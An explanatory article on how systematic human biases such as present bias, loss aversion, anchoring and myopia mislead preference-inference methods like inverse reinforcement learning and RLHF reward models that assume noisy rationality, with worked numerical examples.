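# Why systematic human biases mislead AI systems that infer what people want

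## How AI systems infer what people want from what they do

Intent inference means working out a person's goals or preferences from their behaviour, choices or ratings. AI systems depend on it whenever people do not say what they want. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of social networks, which use a person's past behaviour to choose which stories and advertisements to show. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a widely studied technique, uses observed behaviour to infer a *reward function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the person. Every such inference depends on a model of how people choose. The usual model assumes that people pick better options more often than worse ones and that their errors are random.

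Route recommendation is a large-scale use of the technique. A driver who asks for directions gives a destination but doesn't say how many extra minutes she would accept to avoid an unpaved road. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that infers such trade-offs from 110 million trips. The system learns a penalty for each stretch of road and recommends the route with the lowest total. On trips outside its training data, its recommendations exactly matched about 50% of the routes drivers took, compared with about 43% for a method that chose the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties, a reported relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, the relative gain was 24.1%.

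One case from Nottingham shows where the gain can come from. The map data marked a road as private property because it had a gate, though the gate never closes, so the older cost function favoured a long, narrow detour. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch from drivers' trips, which corrected the error without anyone editing the map. The same mechanism will also reward other things that drivers do regularly, whether for good or bad reasons. According to the paper, the system learns some rewards that do not reflect what users truly prefer, even though the team filtered out noisy and sub-optimal trips.

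### From reward to action, and back

A *state* is the situation a person is in, and an *action* is something the person can do there. On the road map, the states are about 200 million road segments and the actions are turns from one segment to the next. The reward function gives each step a number, which is negative here because every segment takes time or effort. A *policy* is the rule that determines which action the person takes in each state. The *planner* is the process, including the person's biases, that turns a reward function into a policy.

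The formulas below also use the *value* of an action, which is the reward it brings immediately plus the reward the person can expect afterwards. Turning into a slow street can have high value if the street leads to the motorway.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a policy, or a sample of actions from it, and searches for the reward function behind it. A system could instead copy the behaviour, but copying transfers badly to new environments. Ramachandran and Amir point out in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that whoever knows the reward function can compute a new policy when the environment changes. For example, a navigation service that knows how much its users mind each mile of unpaved road can route them to a town that none of them has visited.

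The trouble is that a record of behaviour rarely fits only one reward function. Ramachandran and Amir draw a problem with four states in which someone keeps returning to the same loop. A high reward at any one of three states explains the behaviour equally well. They therefore compute a probability for every candidate reward function, using Bayes' rule:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

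The last term is the *prior*, which is how plausible a reward function was before anyone observed the person's behaviour. The term before it is the *likelihood*, which is how probable the observed behaviour would be if the person had that reward function. Multiplying the two, then rescaling so that the probabilities of all the candidates add up to one, gives how plausible each reward function is now.

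To compute the likelihood, the system has to predict what a person with a given reward function would do, so it needs a planner, which is a theory of how people choose. With a different planner, the system infers a different reward function from the same trips. The Google Maps researchers compared several planners and got the best routes from one that weighs all paths over the next ten steps and follows only the single best path beyond that. They suggest that drivers may plan in roughly this way. The margin was slight (50.3% of routes exactly right, against 50.1% for the next-best planner), so the result is weak evidence about drivers, but it does show that the planner is an empirical assumption that can fit people better or worse.

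### The noisy-rationality formula

The most common planner is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality. Its formula is

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

where exp is the exponential function and β is the *rationality coefficient*, the number that sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. (Ramachandran and Amir, like Evans and colleagues, write it as α.) To get actual probabilities, one computes the exponential for every available action and divides each by the sum. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely. As β grows towards infinity, the person always takes the best one.

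With two options the formula shrinks to something easy to work by hand:

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

where the gap is the difference in value. Take a commuter for whom the motorway is worth 1 unit more than the coast road. At β = 1 the formula has her on the motorway on 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 73% of mornings. At β = 2 it is 1 / (1 + 0.14) = 88%.

Now suppose a system has to infer her preference. It starts with two equally plausible reward functions, one in which the motorway is better by 1 unit and one in which the coast road is. She takes the motorway once. With β = 1, that choice has probability 0.73 under the first reward function and 0.27 under the second, so the first is now 73% likely. After ten mornings, she has taken the motorway seven times and the coast road three times. Each motorway trip multiplies the odds in favour of the first reward function by 2.72, and each coast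 trip divides them by the same number. The four surplus motorway trips therefore leave odds of about 55 to 1, a probability of 98%. A higher β makes each choice stronger evidence, so if the system had assumed β = 2, the same ten trips would have given odds of nearly 3,000 to 1.

A system need not restrict itself to two candidates. Given how often a person picks an option, it can solve the formula for the gap:

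gap = (1/β) × ln(share / (1 − share))

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Share of choices going to option A | Inferred advantage of A if β = 1 | Inferred advantage of A if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The share of the time a person picks A determines only the product of β and the gap in value between the options. Someone who picks A 88% of the time may care a good deal about the difference and choose unreliably, or care half as much and choose with twice the β. To tell these apart, the system needs a separate estimate of β, and in practice it seldom has a measurement. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek et al., 2022) reports that earlier work typically left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it at a rule-of-thumb value. The inferred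 sign of the gap, however, is the same for any β above zero, because the system always infers that a person values the option she picks less than half the time less than the other.

### The same formula for ratings of answers

Developers of language models also use this inference, usually under another name. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A network called a *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the answers raters prefer, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

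The link between scores and ratings is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each item i has a strength p(i) above zero, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the usual next step, which is to write each strength as the exponential of a score r:

P(i preferred to j) = exp(r(i)) / (exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j))))

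This is the commuter's formula with β = 1 and two answers in place of two roads. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded ratings as probable as possible. In Bayesian terms, that means treating all sets of scores as equally plausible at first, then keeping only the most plausible set given the ratings.

The method predates chatbots. For *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and said which they preferred. The paper compares the inferred rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. It also assumes that people answer at random in 10% of comparisons. The formula alone predicts almost no mistakes when one clip is much better, but this assumption caps the predicted share of choices for the better clip at 95%. That is a sensible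 allowance for slips of attention, though it still treats random answers as equally likely to favour either clip.

Other kinds of behaviour can be modelled the same way. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proposes treating many forms of feedback as noisy choices from a set of options, including options the person never sees listed. Ghosal and colleagues apply this idea to someone pressing a robot's stop button. They treat the moment of pressing as a choice among all the moments when the person could have stopped the robot, with probabilities given by the exponential formula.

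### Where the assumption came from

The formula predates its use in AI. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the relative odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is on offer. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows that the exponential form follows from this with few added assumptions. Suppose the odds between two options depend only on the gap in their values. If the motorway is worth 1 unit more than the coast road, which is worth 1 unit more than a farm track, then the odds of motorway over coast road, times the odds of coast road over track, must equal the odds of motorway over track. The odds for a gap of 2 are therefore the square of the odds for a gap of 1. If odds multiply whenever gaps add, and favour the better option, they must grow exponentially with the gap.

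Luce's condition is known to work poorly when some options are near copies of others. A driver who values two roads equally takes each half the time. If a third road opens that is nearly identical to the first, the condition predicts that the driver will take each road a third of the time, so the second road loses traffic although nothing about it has changed. *LESS is More* (2020) calls this the duplicates problem and argues that it matters for robots, because they choose among continuous movements with countless near copies. Pitis likewise defends the condition only for options that are independent of one another.

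Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) at first assumed that the observed behaviour contained no errors. Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of the problem for control engineering in 1964, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first machine-learning algorithms for it in 2000. Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, starts from "observed, optimal behavior" and identifies the reward functions under which that behaviour is the best possible. But real people make mistakes. If the model assumes that a driver never errs, a single wrong turn gives the driver's true reward function a likelihood of zero.

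Modelling people's choices as noisy solved that problem. Ramachandran and Amir put the exponential formula into Bayes' rule, noting that it satisfies their assumptions and is "easy to reason with". A year later, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived a closely related formula in a different way. They had over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and wanted a probability for every possible route. They required that the predicted routes match the drivers' average use of motorways, left turns and so on, and chose the most evenly spread probabilities that met this condition. In the resulting model, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route covered 79% of the distance the driver actually drove, against 72% for a prediction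 based on travel time alone.

Ziebart and colleagues apply the noise to whole routes, whereas Ramachandran and Amir apply it to one action at a time, and the two methods can give different predictions. Suppose there are three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. With noise over routes, each route gets a third of the traffic. With noise over actions, the traffic splits in half at the first fork, and the half on the shared stretch splits again later, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. A modeller who assumes that people make random errors therefore still has to choose what the randomness applies to.

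The assumption is appealing partly because it tolerates mistakes, giving every action some chance of being chosen. It is also easy to compute. In Ziebart and colleagues' setting, where each turn leads to a known road, the fitting problem is convex, so standard methods find the best answer without getting stuck on a worse one. Finally, it describes a person's psychology with a single number, β. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* gives a formal defence of this simplicity. Suppose one knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average. The most evenly spread probabilities consistent with that shortfall are those of noisy rationality, with the size of the shortfall setting β. The paper concludes that the formula adds no other assumptions about how the person chooses. The mathematics is right, but spreading the probabilities evenly means predicting that the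 chance of an error depends only on how much worse the chosen option is, and people may not behave that way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reviews several such justifications and still concludes that accurate inference needs richer models of human choice.

### What the formula assumes about mistakes

The first assumption is that a person's choices are independent of one another given the reward function, so a mistake on Monday does not make a mistake on Tuesday more or less likely. Ramachandran and Amir state that this holds if the person is trying to maximise total reward and her policy does not change with time or with what she did and saw earlier. The probability of a whole record is then the product of the probabilities of the single choices, as in the ten mornings above.

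The second commitment is that the chance of a mistake depends only on the loss, meaning the value the person gives up by choosing the worse option. The odds of picking a worse option over a better one are exp(−β × loss). At β = 1, a person makes a 1-unit mistake 27% of the time, a 2-unit mistake 12% of the time and a 5-unit mistake 0.7% of the time. Two mistakes with the same loss are equally likely, regardless of how tempting one of them looked or which option came first on the screen. RLHF inherits this assumption. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, observe that the standard practice of fixing β treats every departure from a rater's true preferences as uniform random noise.

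The two commitments together determine what the system infers from a repeated mistake. Suppose the commuter takes the coast road ten mornings in a row, although the motorway is worth 2 units more to her. At β = 1, the formula gives those ten choices a probability of about 6 in 10 billion. If the coast road were worth 2 units more, the same choices would have a probability of 28%. The system therefore strongly favours the conclusion that she values the coast road more. That inference is justified as long as her errors are independent, but human errors often are not.

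## Human errors that repeat instead of cancelling out

The commuter who took the coast road ten mornings in a row may have made one mistake ten times, a possibility that noisy rationality leaves out. To describe it, split her judgement of the two roads on a given morning into three parts:

judged advantage of the motorway = true advantage + shift + slip

The true advantage is how much better the motorway is by her own reward function. The slip changes from morning to morning and averages zero, while the shift stays the same. A *systematic deviation*, or *bias*, is a departure from the best choice caused by the shift. It does not average out, because the shift is in the same direction every time. Suppose the motorway is 2 units better and the shift is −3. On a typical morning she acts as if the coast road were better by 1 unit, and at β = 1 she takes the motorway 27% of the time instead of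 88%.

When a driver chooses between two roads, every mistake means taking the worse one, so the direction of her mistakes cannot prove a bias. Her mistakes show a bias when their probability depends on something other than how much worse that road is. Suppose she cares only about total travel time, but she avoids the motorway when there is a queue at the start of the trip and not when there is an equally long queue at the end. The position of the queue then affects her choice even though it doesn't affect her travel time.

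### One habit with four explanations

The same trips along the coast could come from any of four causes, which respond to different changes.

| Cause | Why she takes the coast road | What would change her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | She misses the motorway turning now and then | Nothing in particular; ten misses in a row would be a freak event |
| False belief | She thinks roadworks still block the motorway | Telling her that the roadworks have finished |
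| Bias | The motorway begins with a queue and saves time only later, so each evening she plans to take it and each morning she gives in | Having her commit to a road the evening before |
| Unusual preference | She enjoys the sea view more than she minds the extra minutes | Nothing, even if she is well informed and chooses in advance |

A false belief also produces the same mistake every day for as long as it lasts. Accurate information corrects a false belief but may not correct a bias. Evans and colleagues list persistent false beliefs, poor planning and inconsistency over time as systematic ways people depart from the best choice. Their example is someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

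### Present bias

*Present bias* means giving extra weight to what comes immediately, so that plans made in advance are later reversed. The best-known formula for it is *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies the value of a reward by

1 / (1 + k × delay)

where k sets how steeply the person discounts. Take k = 1 with delays in days. A payment of $100 now keeps its full value of 100, while $110 tomorrow is worth 110 / 2 = 55, so the person takes the $100. Move both payments back by 30 days and the values become 100 / 31 = 3.23 and 110 / 32 = 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. As the dates approach, the preference flips when the smaller payment is nine days off. Any k above 0.1 produces a reversal of this kind at some point.

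*Exponential* discounting, the standard assumption in economics, cannot produce this reversal, because each day of waiting removes the same percentage of a reward's value. Someone who discounts by 5% a day values the later payment at 110 × 0.95 = 104.5 when the choice is immediate. Moving both payments a month away shrinks their values by the same proportion, so even a very impatient person who discounts this way never changes a plan.

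The reversal is only a tendency. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues write in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) that people typically choose to wait when both payments are a month away, but sometimes take the $100 when the day comes.

A present-biased person's behavior also depends on whether she expects the reversal. A *naive* agent assumes that her future self will weigh the options as she does now, while a *sophisticated* agent predicts her own change of mind. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with Alice and Beth, who have similar tastes and walk through a small town looking for a place to eat. Both prefer a vegetarian cafe, and the shortest way there passes a doughnut shop.

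Suppose the doughnut is worth 6 and the cafe 10, with k = 1 per step, and the doughnut shop is four steps away and the cafe five. At the start the doughnut is worth 6 / 5 = 1.2 and the cafe 10 / 6 = 1.67, so Alice, who is naive, sets off for the cafe. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth its full 6 and the cafe, one step further on, is worth 10 / 2 = 5, so she goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, foresees that she would go in too if she took that route. A seven-step detour to the cafe avoids the shop and is worth 10 / 8 = 1.25 at the start, more than the doughnut's 1.2, so she takes the detour.

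An observer who doesn't know about present bias will find both walks odd. Alice skips a nearer branch of the same doughnut chain, so her route makes little sense whether she wanted a doughnut or a salad. To this observer, Beth seems to enjoy long walks.

#### How large present bias is

Experimenters usually measure present bias with a simpler formula, *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. It discounts exponentially, then multiplies everything that is not immediate by one extra number, the present-bias factor. A factor of 1 means no present bias, and lower numbers mean more. (Economists write this factor with the same Greek letter as the rationality coefficient, but the two are unrelated.)

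Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, pooled 220 estimates of the present-bias factor from 28 articles. In the experiments, people divided a sum of money or an amount of tedious work between an earlier and a later date, at varying interest rates. About 77% of the estimates were below 1. The pooled factor was 0.98 to 0.99 for money, depending on the statistical method, and 0.88 to 0.91 for effort. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, covered 86 studies and found stronger present bias. They estimated a factor of 0.938 for money, after correcting for selective reporting, and 0.750 for non-monetary rewards (95% confidence interval 0.643 to 0.857). The estimate for effort fell between those for money and for rewards that people consume.

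Leaving ordinary discounting aside, each factor implies a premium for waiting. At 0.750, a treat tomorrow has to be a third better than a treat now before the person will wait for it. At 0.938, the factor for money, the later sum has to be only 7% larger, so the average subject would wait for the $110 and the textbook reversal would not happen. Imai and colleagues' figures for effort imply a premium of 10 to 14%.

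People probably show less present bias with money because they do not consume it when they receive it. The theory of present bias concerns when someone enjoys or suffers something, but a person who takes $100 today may spend it next month. Imai and colleagues also cite an experiment on work in which a delay of a few hours substantially reduced present bias, so "immediate" seems to mean very soon.

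There is less evidence for effort than for money, with 24 estimates from nine studies in Imai and colleagues' main analysis. They found signs that researchers were more likely to report present bias than its absence. One correction for this moved the effort factor to 0.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from no bias, while two others left it at 0.90 and 0.93. The version published in 2021 adds that the gap between money and other rewards narrows after correction. Cheung and colleagues, however, found no evidence of selective reporting for non-monetary rewards. Present bias for things people consume or endure therefore looks real, but its average size remains uncertain and estimates vary considerably between studies.

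### Myopia

*Myopia* means ignoring or heavily discounting consequences beyond a short horizon. People often use the word for steep discounting, but a short planning horizon works differently. Someone who discounts gives every future reward some weight, so a large enough reward will sway her no matter how far off it is. Someone who plans only three steps ahead gives no weight to a more distant reward until it comes within those three steps. For example, a reward of 1,000 five steps away is worth 167 now under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, but nothing under a three-step horizon.

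Shah and colleagues show how the behaviour differs using simulated agents on a small grid with several rewards. The naive hyperbolic agent plans to reach the largest reward but stops at a smaller one when it gets close to it. The myopic agent goes straight to a small reward nearby because it doesn't plan far enough ahead to take the largest one into account.

The two faults also call for different help. Pointing out a distant consequence can change the choice of someone who had not thought that far ahead, but it does little for a smoker who knows the risks and smokes anyway. Shah and colleagues derive the short horizon from limits on computation, which fits the view that many biases are sensible shortcuts for a mind that cannot think everything through.

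### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published *prospect theory* in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. They meant it to replace *expected utility* theory, which holds that people multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Prospect theory changes this calculation in three places.

The first change is the *reference point*. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting level, not as amounts of total wealth. A $100 bonus is a gain to someone who expected nothing but may feel like a loss to someone who expected $200.

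*Loss aversion* then makes a loss weigh more than a gain of the same size. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, give the usual formula, here with the curvature that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992:

value of a gain of x = x^0.88

value of a loss of x = −λ × x^0.88

The loss aversion coefficient is λ. Losses and gains weigh the same when λ = 1, and losses weigh more when λ is above 1. The exponent of 0.88 makes each further dollar matter a little less than the one before.

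The third change is *probability weighting*. In place of the probability p itself, people act on a weight w(p), which overstates small chances. For a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss, the whole calculation is

value of gamble = w(p) × value of gain + w(1 − p) × value of loss

A coin toss that pays $110 on heads and costs $100 on tails earns $5 a throw on average. The value of the gain is 110^0.88 = 62.6. Using Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate of 2.25 for the loss-aversion coefficient λ, the value of the loss is −2.25 × 100^0.88 = −129.5. With both probability weights left at one half, the gamble's value is (62.6 − 129.5) / 2, or about −33, so a person with these preferences turns it down. She would accept only if heads paid more than $251.

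Probability weighting can instead make people overvalue a gamble. A ticket with a 1% chance of $100 is worth $1 on average. If a person gives that 1% chance the weight of a 5% chance, the formula puts the ticket's value to her at about $3.30. So the same person can refuse a favourable coin toss and overpay for a lottery ticket without making a random error in either choice.

#### Replication across 19 countries

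The 1979 results came from groups of 64 to 141 students and university staff answering hypothetical questions. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. In the pooled data, 94% of the questions gave the original result, as did 12 of the 13 contrasts, which are pairs of questions chosen to reveal departures from expected utility.

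However, the effects were generally weaker than in 1979. When each question in each country is counted as a separate test, 81% of the original effects reappeared and 77% of the measured effects were smaller than the first time. Replication rates varied less between countries (69% to 94%) than between questions (15% to 100%). The *reflection effect*, the claim that people's attitude to risk flips when gains become losses, had the weakest support. One contrast meant to demonstrate this effect was replicated in only 16% of the countries.

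Prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices, compared with about 44% for expected utility. That figure is generous, because any choice that fits expected utility also fits some version of prospect theory. A stricter measure is the 47% of choices that fit prospect theory but not expected utility. Individuals also didn't follow prospect theory consistently. Most commonly, a person's choices fit prospect theory but not expected utility on five of the 13 contrasts. Prospect theory therefore describes groups better than individuals, which matters for a system that has to infer what one user wants.

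#### The dispute over loss aversion

Ruggeri and colleagues did not set out to measure λ, and researchers disagree about its size. The much-quoted 2.25 is a median from 25 graduate students who made hypothetical choices. Brown and colleagues gathered 607 estimates from 150 articles, and in the version they published in 2024 they put the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. They also describe two earlier, narrower analyses. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) pooled 109 estimates from consumers' brand choices and got 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. Walasek and colleagues (2018) fitted the same model to the raw data from 17 articles and got 1.31.

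The gap is easier to judge in dollars. The table keeps the exponent at 0.88 and the odds at fifty-fifty throughout.

| Estimate of λ | Origin | Win needed to offset an even chance of losing $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | No loss aversion | $100 |
| 1.31 | Walasek and colleagues | $136 |
| 1.49 to 1.73 | Neumann and Böckenholt | $157 to $186 |
| 1.955 | Brown and colleagues | $214 |
| 2.25 | Tversky and Kahneman (1992) | $251 |

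These averages all agree, but they may not represent the general population, because most of the earlier evidence comes from students. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025) ran three surveys representative of the US population, with 3,000 participants in total and real money at stake. Around half the population were *loss tolerant*, meaning that they accepted gambles that included a loss and had a negative average payoff. Earlier studies and expert predictions had put the loss-averse share at 70 to 90%. In an earlier version of the paper, Chapman and colleagues report that loss aversion is more common among people with high cognitive ability, which would help explain why university samples show so much of it.

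Differences in people's attitudes to losses are not just measurement error. Chapman and colleagues found that a person's attitude to losses was about as stable over time as measures of risk aversion, and that loss-tolerant people more often reported recent gambling and financial shocks. A system that corrected every user's choices as if losses weighed twice as much as gains (λ = 2) would therefore misread roughly half of the US population, and would correct many of those people's choices in the wrong direction.

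Averages can even hide an effect altogether. *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's expectations set their reference point. In one of its two experiments, 500 students chose how many lines of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a line. Otherwise they would get a fixed sum, either $20 or nothing, however much they had done. The fixed sum was more likely to be $20 in one condition and nothing in the other. Since it did not depend on the work, neither expected utility nor a reference point unrelated to expectations predicts any difference in effort between the conditions.

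The researchers had first measured each student's attitude to gains and losses. Of the 1,524 subjects across both experiments, about three quarters were loss-averse and one quarter weighed gains more heavily than losses. The more loss-averse a person was, the more the change in expectations tended to affect her behaviour. In one of the experiments, the people who weighed gains more heavily responded in the opposite direction. If the researchers had assumed that everyone was loss-averse, they would have found little or no evidence that expectations matter.

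None of these experiments settles whether loss aversion is a mistake. Chapman and colleagues call attitudes to gains and losses an important economic preference. If losing $100 hurts someone more than winning $110 pleases her, and she would still say so after reflection, she is right to turn down the coin toss. But her refusal reflects a bias if she overestimates how much losing would hurt and later regrets having refused.

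### Anchoring and other errors of judgement

A person can also choose badly because she misjudges a quantity, such as a price, a probability or a length of time. In *anchoring*, a number that someone has just considered pulls the next number she gives toward it. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) recounts an early demonstration by Tversky and Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the number of African nations in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. Higher numbers on the wheel led to higher estimates, although the subjects could see that the wheel's number came up by chance.

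Ariely and colleagues applied the trick to shopping. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and Belgian chocolates, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student first said whether she would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then stated the most she would pay. A random draw could turn either answer into a real purchase. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 for the keyboard on average, compared with $16 for students in the bottom fifth. Across the six products, students with above-median numbers offered 57 to 107% more than the rest.

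Social security numbers are assigned by chance, so the two groups should have had the same tastes on average. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same researchers argue that one person may value an item at $10 or at $30 depending on chance factors like these numbers. A system that took the offers at face value would wrongly infer that the groups had different preferences.

The error would be hard to catch by checking the data for consistency. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine above the lesser one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, use an arbitrary first answer to settle on a point within it, and then keep later answers consistent with the first. An algorithm that learned from these students would rank similar products correctly but get their dollar values wrong.

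In a second experiment, 132 participants heard an unpleasant noise and said how much money they would need to hear it again. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for 40. Experience with the noise did not reduce the influence of the first number. The difference of about 50% is much smaller than the threefold gap for the keyboard, and even this smaller effect may not carry over to other settings. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the manipulation in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. The classroom result is better evidence that anchoring can distort a valuation than it is of the usual size of the distortion.

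The *availability heuristic* is the tendency to judge events as more likely when they come to mind easily. A commuter who drives past a motorway pile-up may overestimate the risk of a crash for weeks afterwards. The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. Both produce false beliefs, but unlike the commuter's outdated belief about the roadworks, these err in a predictable direction, and correcting one does not prevent the next.

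Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. It would be absurd to conclude that she likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. But if we assume only noisy rationality, we can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Anyone who knows about the planning fallacy will pick the first explanation, but that knowledge has to come from outside the record of her actions.

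## Why more data does not correct a biased inference

A longer record of someone's choices averages out her random slips, but it doesn't make up for not knowing her biases, because it only measures a bias more precisely.

### Videos or an evening course

Each evening a woman chooses between watching videos and going to a course. The videos are fun at the time but leave her tired and behind on her work the next day. The course is only mildly pleasant but benefits her the next day.

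| | Tonight | Tomorrow | True total | Total with tomorrow halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 6 | −4 | 2 | 4 |
| Course | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

She has present bias and counts everything after tonight at half its value. The course is better by 3, but when she chooses, videos seem better by 1. With β = 2, she picks videos on 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 88% of evenings.

Now suppose a recommendation system observes her choices. It assumes noisy rationality with β = 2 and no present bias, and solves for the gap: (1/2) × ln(0.88 / 0.12) = 1. It infers that videos are better by 1, when they are worse by 3. The whole error of 4 units comes from the system's assumption about how she plans. After 100 evenings, a 95% interval around the estimate runs from about 0.7 to 1.3. After 10,000 evenings, it runs from 0.97 to 1.03, but the estimate is still 4 units from the true value of −3.

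To see how quickly confidence in the wrong answer grows, compare two hypotheses: that videos are better by 1, and that the course is better by 3, which is the truth. Under the true values, noisy rationality predicts videos on only 0.25% of evenings. Each evening of videos therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong hypothesis by 356, and each evening at the course divides them by 8.4. In natural logarithms these are +5.88 and −2.12, so the average evening adds

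0.88 × 5.88 − 0.12 × 2.12 ≈ 4.9 nats

of evidence against the truth. A *nat* is the unit of evidence in natural logarithms, and one nat multiplies the odds by 2.72. An average evening multiplies them by about 137. If the system started out a million to one in favour of the true values, three evenings would typically be enough to overturn that. If it started with even odds, after ten evenings they would be about 10^21 to 1 for the wrong answer.

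The system would have done better to ignore her choices and keep its even odds. In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) also found in *Human irrationality* that treating a biased person as noisily rational could give worse results than keeping the prior.

### Why re-estimating β does not help

Assuming a different positive β would not correct the error because, as with the commuter, it would change only the size of the inferred advantage, not its sign. The product of β and the inferred advantage is fixed at 2, so the system would infer that videos are better by 4 at β = 0.5 and by 0.2 at β = 10. The formula would recover the true gap of −3 only with β = −2/3, which describes someone who tends to pick whatever is worse for her. With that β, the system would misread all her choices that have no delayed consequences, such as which of two films to watch tonight.

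Suppose instead that the system knew the true values and had to estimate β from her choices. The best fit would be β = 0, which represents choosing at random. Noise is the only kind of error in the formula, so the system can't attribute her mistakes to anything else.

In their 2017 essay *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans show both mistakes in one simulation. A woman has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1 unit, and finishing brings a reward that the observer has to infer. The reward shrinks slightly with each day of delay, so a perfectly rational person would do the work on the first day or never, but she waits until the last day.

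Steinhardt and Evans ran the inference with two models. One assumes noisy rationality with an unknown amount of noise, and the other also allows for hyperbolic discounting. After six days of waiting, the noisy-rationality model wrongly assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finishes it on day nine, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it started, because the model can fit the whole sequence only by treating her behaviour as very noisy. Nine days of observation therefore leave it with almost no information about what she wants. The model that allows for discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

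### Belief settles on the closest wrong answer

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the model of human choice that a system assumes and the way people choose. Statisticians have a general result about what happens to a Bayesian's beliefs in this situation. It uses the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how far a model's predictions lie from what happens. For a choice between two options it is

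p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

where p is the actual share of evenings with videos and q is the share that a candidate reward function predicts. The divergence is zero when the prediction is exactly right. The table gives it for five candidates, with β = 2 throughout.

| Candidate advantage of videos | Predicted share of videos | Divergence from the actual 88% (nats per choice) |
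|---|---|---|
| −3 (the truth) | 0.25% | 4.92 |
| −1 | 12% | 1.52 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.33 |
| +1 | 88% | 0 |
| +3 | 99.75% | 0.35 |

On average, each choice favors the candidate with the smaller divergence over any rival by the difference between their divergences. The prior contributes a fixed amount, so enough choices will outweigh it. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states that, for a finite list like this one, belief concentrates on the candidate with the smallest divergence if there is only one such candidate, every divergence is finite and the prior rules out nobody on the list. If we remove +1 from the list, belief settles on 0, the hypothesis that she is indifferent. The true values have the largest divergence in the table, so they lose to every other candidate.

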